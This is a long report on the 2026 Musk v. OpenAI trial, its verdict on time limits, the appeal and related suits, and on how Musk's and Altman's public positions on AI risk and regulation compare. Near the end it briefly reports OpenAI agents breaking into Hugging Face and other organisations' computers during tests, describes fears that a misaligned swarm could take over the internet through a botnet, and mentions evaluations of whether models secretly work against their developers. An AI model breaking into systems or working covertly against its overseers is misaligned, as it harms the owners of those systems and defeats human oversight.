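In August 2024, Musk asked the court to declare that the defendants held their gains for his benefit and to order them to transfer those gains to him. That request is difficult to reconcile with the idea of a charitable trust. If he had given his money for the benefit of humanity, the gains should have gone to that purpose. He changed the request in April 2026, three weeks before the trial, which corrected the problem. The change also made it harder to argue to a jury that Musk, the world's richest man, was suing for personal gain.

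Musk's change of plan is some evidence that he cared about more than the money, though a competitor would also have benefited from it. A payment of up to $109.4 billion would have hurt investors in OpenAI's business and left the business less to spend on chips, whoever received the money. Paying it to OpenAI's nonprofit would have made the nonprofit far richer without requiring OpenAI to change how it tested its models.

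Removing Altman came closer to being a safety measure. Musk had argued that Altman was deceitful and that the board could no longer restrain him. If he was right, AGI would be safer with someone else in charge. Brockman and Sutskever had reasoned the same way about Musk in 2017.

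## What did the trial and the verdict settle?

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and ended three weeks later with a finding that Musk had sued too late. More than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days, but the jurors never decided whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases. Nine jurors would first decide whether Musk had proved his claims and brought them in time. If he had, she would set the remedies. Musk had to show it was more likely than not that he had given OpenAI his $38 million for a specific purpose and that OpenAI had then departed from that purpose. She gave the example of a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease, according to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans*.

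Musk's lawyers said he had given the money to develop AI safely and openly for humanity, not to make anybody rich. OpenAI said he had made a general gift to a charity. Specific and general gifts are hard to tell apart here because OpenAI did only AI research, so anyone who gave to it in 2016 was paying for that research, whether or not they attached conditions.

OpenAI could win by persuading the jurors that no trust existed, that it had kept to the trust's terms, that Musk had waited too long to sue, or that he had behaved too badly himself to deserve a remedy. Microsoft argued mainly that it had never known of any conditions on Musk's gifts.

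### What the jurors could hear about extinction

Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. He charged $5,000 an hour and was their only expert on the technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*. He had discussed the risk of human extinction in pre-trial testimony the previous December, PC Gamer reported. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude his opinions as unreliable. She allowed most of them, but not his view of how likely a catastrophe was.

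On 30 April, before the jurors came in, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the judge had ruled out only numerical estimates. He had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe. Piedmont Exedra reported that she told him Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026), Molo told her that "we all could die because of AI". She said she believed that he believed it, but pointed out that Musk was building a company in the same field and that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, also reports her saying that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, but that this trial was not about that question.

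The ruling was probably right, because the true size of the risk has no bearing on whether a gift created a trust or on when the donor learned that something was wrong. Molo argued reasonably that if Musk gave money to make a dangerous technology safe, jurors who understood the danger would find it easier to believe that he had attached conditions. But to judge that, they needed to know only what Musk believed about the danger, and he could tell them himself. The ruling is also unlikely to have changed the result, since the case was decided on a deadline.

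Russell testified the following Monday. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he listed discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis as risks of AI. eWeek adds cyberattacks and misalignment, so he could tell the jurors that an AI might pursue the wrong goals but not that it might kill everyone. He also said that the first company to reach AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and that the struggle to be first was a threat to humanity. This didn't favour either side, because Altman in 2015 and Musk in 2023 had both used the advantage of being first as a reason to join the race.

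By then, Musk had told the jurors most of what Russell couldn't. On 28 April he testified that AI "could kill us all", and gave *The Terminator* as the bad outcome and *Star Trek* as the good one, Fortune (2026) reported. When asked to describe AGI, he added that it was close and that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. Gonzalez Rogers eventually lost patience with the film references and said, "We're not going to talk about extinction in this case," according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off*.

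The jurors therefore heard about extinction from the owner of a competing company, not from the scientist. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk's sincerity rather than disputing his fears. That was sensible, since OpenAI also tells the public that AGI could be dangerous. Both sides told the court that they wanted AGI to be safe and under no one person's control, and each accused the other of trying to control it. Nobody argued that the danger was small or compared ways of reducing it, so the transcript is a poor guide to whose beliefs about risk were right.

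Musk did describe one difference of principle when he testified that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". This is a belief about risk, because pressure from investors might lead a company to skip tests or release a model too soon. But in the same testimony he defended two earlier investments in OpenAI.

### Why did Musk sue when he did?

Musk told the jury that Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments had not been a problem, because the investors' returns were capped. The third deal, in which Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, changed his mind. He learned the proposed terms in late 2022. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, he thought its size and the rights it gave Microsoft were so different from those of the earlier deals that it amounted to "stealing the charity".

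Savitt asked whether OpenAI had kept its word as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk said that depended on the cap, and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit at that point". But the draft Altman sent him in March 2019 set the first investors' cap at 100 times their money, and Musk didn't object. Musk's side also said the 2023 deal removed the caps, although OpenAI kept its capped-profit form until October 2025.

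Musk had a strong legal reason to tell the story this way. The earlier he had seen a betrayal, the more likely it was that his time to sue had run out. He therefore had to say that Microsoft's billion-dollar investment hadn't troubled him in 2019, which fits awkwardly with his view that AGI is safe only in the hands of people who don't answer to investors.

Microsoft also used Musk's quickest protest as evidence against him. In September 2020, two days after OpenAI announced Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3, he posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, first got Musk to confirm earlier testimony that he was "literal" and said what he meant, then showed him the post. Musk replied that he had meant it, but that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was still pursuing its mission and free to release its technology to the public.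 If that is true, the reassurance explains his silence over the next two years better than indifference does.

OpenAI's lawyers were in a similar position, because they had to argue that Musk had known for years about a wrong they said nobody had committed. Testimony from either side about when Musk became worried is therefore less reliable than what he wrote at the time.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk never contacted him to say that its investments broke any special terms, as Quartz (2026) reported. Musk could have, since he had boasted to the same jury that he was the one who could get Nadella on the phone. His failure to call makes it less likely that he thought Microsoft was helping to break a trust. It is weaker evidence of what he thought about OpenAI, because a donor who feels cheated by a charity would normally complain to the charity, as Musk did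 in October 2022.

Altman attributed the lawsuit to jealousy. He said that as OpenAI became more successful, Musk had tried to "beat us down as he started a competitor", according to Bloomberg. Ruwitch reports that Altman also accused Musk of trying to kill OpenAI and poach its staff. According to OPB, he said Musk had abandoned them and "didn't really care about the things I thought he cared about".

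The order of events fits Altman's explanation fairly well, since Musk sued after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous and after he had founded xAI. But Musk sent his "bait and switch" text before ChatGPT came out, so jealousy can't be the whole explanation. Altman was also a defendant guessing at Musk's motives, and his own honesty was in dispute. Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. Molo then questioned him about critical testimony from former colleagues and about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman held a stake, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, Axios reported.

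### Musk on xAI

Savitt spent much of his cross-examination on Musk's other companies. Musk agreed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and xAI all operated for profit, and that xAI hadn't open-sourced its newest models. He also conceded that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, meaning it had trained its own models on their outputs. Savitt also brought up the $97.4 billion bid, which Musk made with investors who presumably wanted a return.

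When asked why he had not founded another nonprofit in the eight years since he left OpenAI, Musk answered, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it." It was probably his best moment on the stand. The answer explains why he felt wronged, but if he believed by 2023 that the first nonprofit was gone and that profit made AGI dangerous, he had more reason to start a second. He avoided detail about xAI because SpaceX, which had bought it, was in the quiet period before a public share sale.

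Savitt also asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk said that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. When Savitt mentioned OpenAI's "safety card", Musk smiled and asked, "Why would it be a card?" The confusion was partly Savitt's fault, because the usual term for this kind of test report is "system card". Musk was objecting to the profit incentive, which a good test report doesn't remove. But he had accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, and he gave the jury no example of a test it had skipped or a model it should have held back.

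### Witnesses from inside OpenAI

Musk's lawyers did better with former OpenAI employees. Rosie Campbell had belonged to a team that studied the risks of AGI and worried especially about a few companies ending up with most of the AI. She testified that OpenAI had come to focus less on research and more on products. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return in November 2023 had less experience with safety. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved both her team and its Superalignment Team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. Piedmont Exedra reported that she left because she saw no opportunity there to do the work she wanted.

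On cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products needed massive computing power but said that such power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This point is central to OpenAI's defence. If she is right, a charity could have studied how to make AGI safe without Microsoft's computers, and the move toward investors was optional. OpenAI's leaders would answer that a laboratory far behind in the race to build AGI has little say in how it turns out.

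Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, testified by video. She said OpenAI's structure was designed to resist pressure from investors but depended on managers keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, then testified about how nonprofit boards normally behave. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said no board should tolerate that, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion relied on facts that Molo still had to prove, and the jurors never ruled on them.

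These witnesses gave the jury better reasons to worry about safety at OpenAI than Musk did. But the events they described mostly took place in 2023 and 2024, so they can't explain why Musk left in 2018 or why he complained in October 2022. By his own account, the Microsoft deal made him realize what was happening at OpenAI.

### The closing arguments

The lawyers made their final arguments on 14 May. Molo concentrated on Altman's honesty. He asked the jurors whether they would walk across a bridge over a chasm if it were built on "Sam Altman's version of truth". He repeatedly mentioned that Brockman's stake was worth $30 billion, though Brockman had promised the charity $100,000 and given it nothing.

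OpenAI's side had stressed that the nonprofit's share of the business was worth about $200 billion. Molo answered that a man who robs a bank of $1 million can't defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). He added that the nonprofit mostly made grants and had hired its first employees only a month before the trial.

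The comparison with a bank robbery leaves out that OpenAI's investors paid for the computers and staff that made the charity's stake valuable. The charity might still have had too small a share. Schizer testified that it gave up valuable rights in 2023 and 2025 without properly working out what they were worth, and that with a more careful board it could have had more. That is an objection to the price of the deals, and it doesn't show that the charity should never have made them or that AGI would have been safer if it had charged more.

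Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jurors that Musk wanted "strings" on his old donations to last forever, and that no document or other witness supported his story. She argued that in 2017 the other founders had been trying to stop him from getting absolute control of AGI. According to Courthouse News' *Rhetoric, accusations pepper close of Musk-Altman courtroom slugfest*, she said his lawyers had kept quiet about his plan to absorb OpenAI into Tesla because it "hurts his ego and his case". Savitt told the court, "We are here because Mr. Musk didn't get his way," and pointed out that Altman and Brockman had come for the closing arguments and Musk hadn't.

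Cohen spoke for Microsoft and finished with the date of Musk's 2020 post. "Just remember the tweet," he told the jurors.

### How the jury reached its verdict

The three claims had different deadlines, which the judge counted back from the date Musk sued each defendant. For OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, that date was August 2024, when he filed in federal court. The judge did not count from the state suit he had filed that February and later dropped.

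| Claim | Against | Time allowed | Date of suit | Cut-off | Jury's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 | Too late |
| Helping in the breach | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 | None |

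A claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before the cut-off that he could bring it. The "should have known" part mattered because of a four-page term sheet from 2018 that described the planned for-profit company and its investors. When Savitt questioned him about it, Musk said he "didn't read the fine print". Molo called OpenAI's argument about this "crazy", saying Musk was busy and had no reason to study the terms of a company he didn't want to invest in. That is believable, but someone who has a document and doesn't read it could still have known what it said, and Eddy reminded the jurors that Musk was one of the world's most sophisticated businessmen.

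The verdict form contained eight questions, with the deadlines first, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, describes how the jurors filled it in on 18 May:

1. The first question was whether the trust claim was too late. They ticked "YES", and the instructions sent them straight to the third question.
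2. The third was whether the claim of unjust enrichment was too late. They again ticked "YES".
3. Those two answers ended the case, so they left the other questions blank and the presiding juror signed the form.

All this took less than two hours. Gonzalez Rogers had meanwhile started the hearing on remedies, and Musk's damages expert, Wazzan, had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted to say there was a verdict, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

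The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its finding, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, as Michigan Public reported. She had twice refused to dismiss the case on this ground before the trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts, and it was the jury's job to settle them.

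The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed because it depended on the claim for the breach itself, which had failed. The jurors never answered the question of whether the Microsoft claim was also too late, though some reports said they had found that it was. So they didn't have to decide whether Musk's 2020 post had started the limitation period, despite Cohen's efforts.

### What the jury did not decide

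The verdict leaves open whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust and whether OpenAI broke it. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes a finding about a deadline as "a statement about timing, not purpose". The jurors could have ticked the same two boxes whether they thought that OpenAI betrayed its donors in 2019 and Musk should have sued then, or that OpenAI did nothing wrong and Musk had in any case known for years about whatever he was complaining of.

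The jurors didn't say when Musk learned of the change or how much he knew. They only had to find that he should have known by August 2021. FindLaw reported that they concluded he was aware before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit, but the verdict form didn't require that finding.

Both lawyers claimed more than the verdict settled. Molo said he believed Musk would have won if the jury had reached the trust claim, which nobody can check. Savitt told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", and that OpenAI is in fact a mission-driven nonprofit, but the jurors had not decided either point.

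### A "calendar technicality"?

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". He wrote that Altman and Brockman had clearly enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!", The Decoder reported. He also called Gonzalez Rogers an activist who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", and said she had granted a licence to loot charities "if you can keep the looting quiet for a few years", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

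This last complaint misdescribes the rule, because the time limit for suing doesn't start to run while a charity's managers succeed in hiding what they are doing. OpenAI had hardly hidden its company, since it announced the capped-profit structure in 2019.

Musk has a better argument about gradual change. During the trial Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. Suppose the shop opens in 2019, expands to another floor in 2021 and sells the paintings in 2023. A donor who sues in 2024 is too late to object to the shop, but not to the sale, and he may have behaved well by giving the museum the benefit of the doubt. The analogy helps Musk only if the 2023 deal was a different kind of act from the earlier ones, not just a larger one. The jurors evidently thought he had known enough before then.

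Savitt denied that the decision was technical. He said it meant that Musk had been "sitting on" his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor he couldn't beat in the market. Objecting late is some evidence that a person accepted the change earlier. A donor who heard in 2019 that investors were coming in, and worried mainly about his own name, probably didn't think they made a catastrophe more likely.

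The verdict doesn't establish Savitt's conclusion about motive. A person can miss a deadline because he is busy, because he trusts old friends or because he doesn't want to spend years in court. Two of the questions the jurors left blank would have brought them closer to Musk's reasons. They covered two other defences OpenAI had raised: that Musk had delayed unreasonably, harming OpenAI, and that his own misconduct made it unfair for him to win.

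### The appeal and the other lawsuits

The day after the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He argued that a precedent for looting charities would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving in America", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. A trial court's decision doesn't set a binding precedent for other courts, though an appeals court's decision might.

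In federal court, a party normally can't appeal until the judge has disposed of the whole case, and this trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims. The rest were still pending, along with OpenAI's counterclaims. Molo said he would ask Gonzalez Rogers to let the appeal go ahead before those were resolved, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. She suggested the appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk should have known is a question of fact, Fortune (2026) reported. Appeals courts correct mistakes of law fairly freely but seldom overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial in Oakland, not a ruling that OpenAI broke a trust.

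Musk's company xAI has also sued OpenAI twice over ordinary business matters. In one case, xAI alleged that OpenAI had obtained its trade secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in June 2026 and didn't allow xAI to rewrite it again, because xAI still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI asked the judge to order xAI to pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). Apple had filed its own trade-secret suit against OpenAI a few days earlier.

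The other suit, in a Texas federal court, alleges that Apple and OpenAI broke antitrust law when Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone. SpaceXAI, as xAI was by then called, settled with Apple in September 2026 but kept its claims against OpenAI. The judge ordered an explanation for dropping one defendant and not the other, according to AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported that OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine SpaceXAI's remaining claims. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear those claims in March 2027.

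## Have Musk and Altman held different views of AI risk since 2023?

Musk and Altman have sounded much alike since 2023 on how dangerous AI is. Both have said it could kill everybody, both have sounded hopeful at times, and in September 2026 they endorsed the same slowdown within 90 minutes of each other. They have differed more over what the law should require, and most over whom they trust with the technology.

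Musk's and Altman's public statements are weaker evidence of what they believe than their private emails from 2015 to 2018. Both men now run companies that need customers, investors and friendly governments, and they can warn about AI with almost no harm to their businesses. Backing a particular law or promising to allow inspections can hurt a company, so those choices are better evidence of their beliefs than warnings are.

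### What they said and signed

| Date | Who | What he said or signed | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Altman | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" | Interview with StrictlyVC |
| March 2023 | Musk | Signs the call for a six-month pause | Open letter |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman | "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" | Senate hearing |
| 23 May 2023 | Musk | "A small likelihood of annihilating humanity", but not zero | Wall Street Journal conference |
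| 30 May 2023 | Altman | Signs a statement on the risk of extinction | Center for AI Safety |
| March 2024 | Musk | The chance that AI ends humanity is "about 10% or 20%" | Abundance Summit |
| September 2024 | Altman | The future will be "so bright that no one can do it justice" | Essay, *The Intelligence Age* |
| February 2025 | Musk | "Only a 20% chance of annihilation" | Joe Rogan's podcast |
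| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | Essay, *The Gentle Singularity* |
| July 2025 | Musk | AI will "most likely" be good for humanity | Launch of a new Grok |
| 12 September 2026 | Musk | "Dario is right" | Post on X |
| 12 September 2026 | Altman | "We need to pace the frontier" | Post on X |

Musk may not have changed his mind, although his estimate seems to rise from "small" to 20 percent. Some people would call 10 percent small, and in 2024 he took his number from Geoffrey Hinton, saying he probably agreed with him. His tone changed more than the figure did. By 2025 he was presenting 20 percent as good news, because it left an 80 percent chance that things would go well.

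In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI risk, writes that a timeline from Musk "means nothing" but that many of his other beliefs seem sincere. Musk's fear of AI is probably sincere, because he has voiced it since 2014. The exact percentage he gives is more like his timelines and deserves little weight.

Altman prefers not to put a number on the risk, so nobody can say whether he or Musk is more afraid. At the Senate hearing he proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. He also wanted outside audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. His later essays are much more optimistic, but he didn't withdraw the warning. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that the first job was to solve alignment, and the next was to make superintelligence cheap and "not too concentrated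 with any person, company, or country". He and Musk had discussed both dangers, misaligned AI and concentrated control, in 2015.

The one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Sutskever and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it. Musk did not, though Hendrycks, whose centre organised the statement, told Reuters that he had invited Musk to sign. Musk is unlikely to have disagreed with the sentence, and that summer Hendrycks became an adviser to Musk's company xAI.

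Musk had signed the pause letter, but Altman had declined to, and said it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Altman did sign the warning, which was easier for him because it required nothing of OpenAI, while a pause would have stopped its training runs. Supporting a pause was also easy for Musk, who had no training runs to stop.

### The California bill

In 2024 both men had to decide whether to support a California bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect employees who reported dangers. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or a comparable disaster.

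On 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. He said it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Wiener replied that companies that left would still be covered, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. He also noted that Kwon had not criticised a single provision.

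Five days later Musk posted on X that this was "a tough call" but that California should "probably pass" the bill. He argued that governments regulate any product that might endanger the public, and said he had favoured regulating AI for over 20 years.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 was hard to reconcile with Altman's Senate testimony. The licences he had proposed were much stricter than the bill, which would not have required permission to release a model. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote of Altman, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." OpenAI could fairly answer that Altman had asked for a federal agency and that 50 different state laws would be a mess. But Congress wasn't close to passing anything similar, so preferring a federal law meant having no law for the time being.

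Musk's support for the bill is the best evidence, among his public positions since 2023, that he wanted AI companies to face some legal restraint. He also had a selfish reason to support it, since he had sued OpenAI for the second time three weeks earlier and stood to gain from anything that slowed it down. But xAI was installing about 100,000 chips in Memphis and would soon have had to obey the law itself, and the cost of audits and paperwork falls more heavily on a young company than on an established one. He may have guessed that Governor Gavin Newsom would veto the bill, as Newsom did on 29 September, in which case he risked little by supporting it. Still, he annoyed people in his own industry and got nothing obvious in return.

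### Later rules

Neither man has been a dependable supporter of regulation since then. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws. In May Altman told senators it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models, a requirement close to the one he had recommended two years earlier. When California took up a milder bill, SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted certain federal or European commitments.

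xAI was selective too. In July 2025 it signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI, but rejected the rest as harmful to innovation. OpenAI signed the whole code. That December xAI sued California over a law that made developers publish summaries of their training data.

By the summer of 2026 Musk had moved some way from his position on SB 1047. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he wanted leading companies to review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to find faults in a model, but they also have a motive to invent faults to delay each other, or to go easy on a company that will soon review them. A state inspector has fewer such motives. The same month Musk endorsed Hassabis's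 plan for governing frontier models, as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* reported, although nine years earlier he had warned his co-founders that Hassabis might become a dictator.

### 12 September 2026

The phrase "pace the frontier" came from employees. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signers, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

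That month a swarm of OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. In *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, Murphy (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee resigned in September and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives".

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a few days later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since roughly that summer AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable one could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

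1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
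3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, whatever the others did. Amodei, who wasn't asking anyone to stop training models, wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, Altman could refuse a pause in 2023 and want a slowdown in 2026 without contradicting himself.

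Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, Musk quoted it an hour later with the words "Dario is right", Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis followed at 7 p.m. Berkowitz adds that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but this overlooks the letter Musk signed in 2023. In 2020 Musk had written that his confidence in Amodei on safety was "not high", so his opinion of Amodei, at least, had changed.

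Altman promised more than Musk, whose three-word statement included no commitment. Altman called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same" (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

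### What had followed by December

President Trump rejected the idea within two days, calling it a "sick conspiracy" and saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). According to Grech, neither Musk nor Altman had defended the position again by 17 September.

On 29 September Trump hosted the companies at the White House, where Musk represented SpaceX and Brockman represented OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed a one-page accord, which Trump described as "morally binding". The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the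 terms by saying that the companies would press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

The accord had no dates until early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each of the six then agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January they are to set minimum internal standards and will aim to hold a board review. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The point of Amodei's essay was to limit how fast companies improve their models, and none of the five items does this.

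OpenAI also acted on Altman's separate promise, announcing agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR, an independent evaluator, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may remove confidential material from Apollo's reports, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

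Assessors have real access, but less than an employee has. They may speak freely only with approved staff and can't read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that outsiders find their blind spots by talking with employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short, and noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

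Altman has therefore done part of what he said he would. Musk cannot be accused of breaking such a promise because he never made one, but Altman offered more.

### Doubts about the agreement

All three chief executives had something to gain from sounding careful. Congress was threatening to act before the midterm elections, and Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by big companies to get rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself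 at all.

The timing was both useful and awkward for Altman. On the day of the accord, as Basu noted, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. Some months after those warnings, its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so staying off the stock market hardly left it short of money. Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings at OpenAI proved self-policing is dangerous.

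Grech complains that Musk's endorsement required no sacrifice from him. A month earlier, Musk had promised that his next Grok would "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). He also had a commercial tie to Amodei's company, Anthropic. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) describes how he agreed in May to rent it computing power, less than three months after calling it "evil". Musk may well have agreed with Amodei anyway, but three friendly words about an important customer are weak evidence that he did.

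A more basic problem is that nobody said how much of a slowdown would be enough. Amodei wrote that democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over China. Someone who thinks that lead is two years and someone who thinks it is two months could both agree with his essay, but they would run their companies very differently.

### Whom each would trust

Musk and Altman may also want a slowdown for different reasons. In August 2026 Musk told employees of Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, so SpaceX must build it first. Landymore objected that if nobody can control it, it doesn't matter who builds it. A better reading is that once humans lose control, the AI's own goals will decide what happens, and whoever builds it has the best chance of choosing those goals. That fits Musk's hope that a curious AI would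 spare us. On this reading, a slowdown gives the right builder more time to get the AI's character right. Amodei, whose plan Altman endorsed, wants a slowdown so that people have time to keep understanding and controlling what they build.

On Musk's reading, who builds AI matters a great deal, and he has never thought it should be Altman. In 2023 he worried that Microsoft might control OpenAI more than its own leaders realised, according to Fortune (2023). He doesn't distrust every competitor, though. After meeting Anthropic's staff he said that nobody had set off his "evil detector", as the Star-Telegram reported, and in July he called the company the leader in AI. When someone on X remarked that he could "kill" Anthropic, he said he didn't intend to, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Anthropic uses computers that Musk owns,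 which may make it easier for him to trust the company.

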